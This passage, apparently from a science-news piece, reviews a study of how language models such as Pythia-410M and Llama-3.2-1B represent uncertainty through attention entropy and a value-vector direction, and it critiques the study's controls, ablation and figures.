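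Attention also became more concentrated with depth. Its entropy fell by 82% from the first to the last layer in Pythia-410M and by 5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values. The researchers interpret a large fall as the gradual elimination of hypotheses. A growing attention sink would also lower the entropy, so entropy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

The paper applied PCA to the last token's value vectors in the last layer, with one point per prompt. Position along the first direction correlated with the entropy of the next-token prediction. On mixed prompts, the absolute rank correlations were 0.59 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.34 for Phi-2 and 0.32 for Pythia-410M. Some correlation is likely in any working model because the last layer feeds directly into the prediction. The paper also gives contradictory figures for how much of the variance this direction explains in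 Pythia-410M, with 80% in one place and 12 to 25% in another.

A test with short prompts resembled the artificial tasks more closely. Each prompt listed up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", and Bayes' rule gave a reference value for the remaining uncertainty. Position along the first direction had a rank correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80 with this value in four models, but only 0.03 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Shuffling the labels among the words mostly stopped the movement along the direction, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that the models respond to evidence. However, their formula uses only the number of labels of each kind, which shuffling doesn't change, so it predicts the same movement with shuffled labels.

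They also removed this direction from the values in five layers of Pythia-410M. The correlation between position along the direction and entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, an almost inevitable result of the removal, but the match between the model's predictions and the Bayesian reference changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction reflects the computation but doesn't perform it. By contrast, substituting a point on Haiku's curve changed Haiku's predictions.

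The model may still represent uncertainty geometrically, with the information spread over many directions. The intervention also covered only one small model on one artificial task. The study can't show whether language models follow Bayes' rule on ordinary text, because nobody knows the correct probabilities there.
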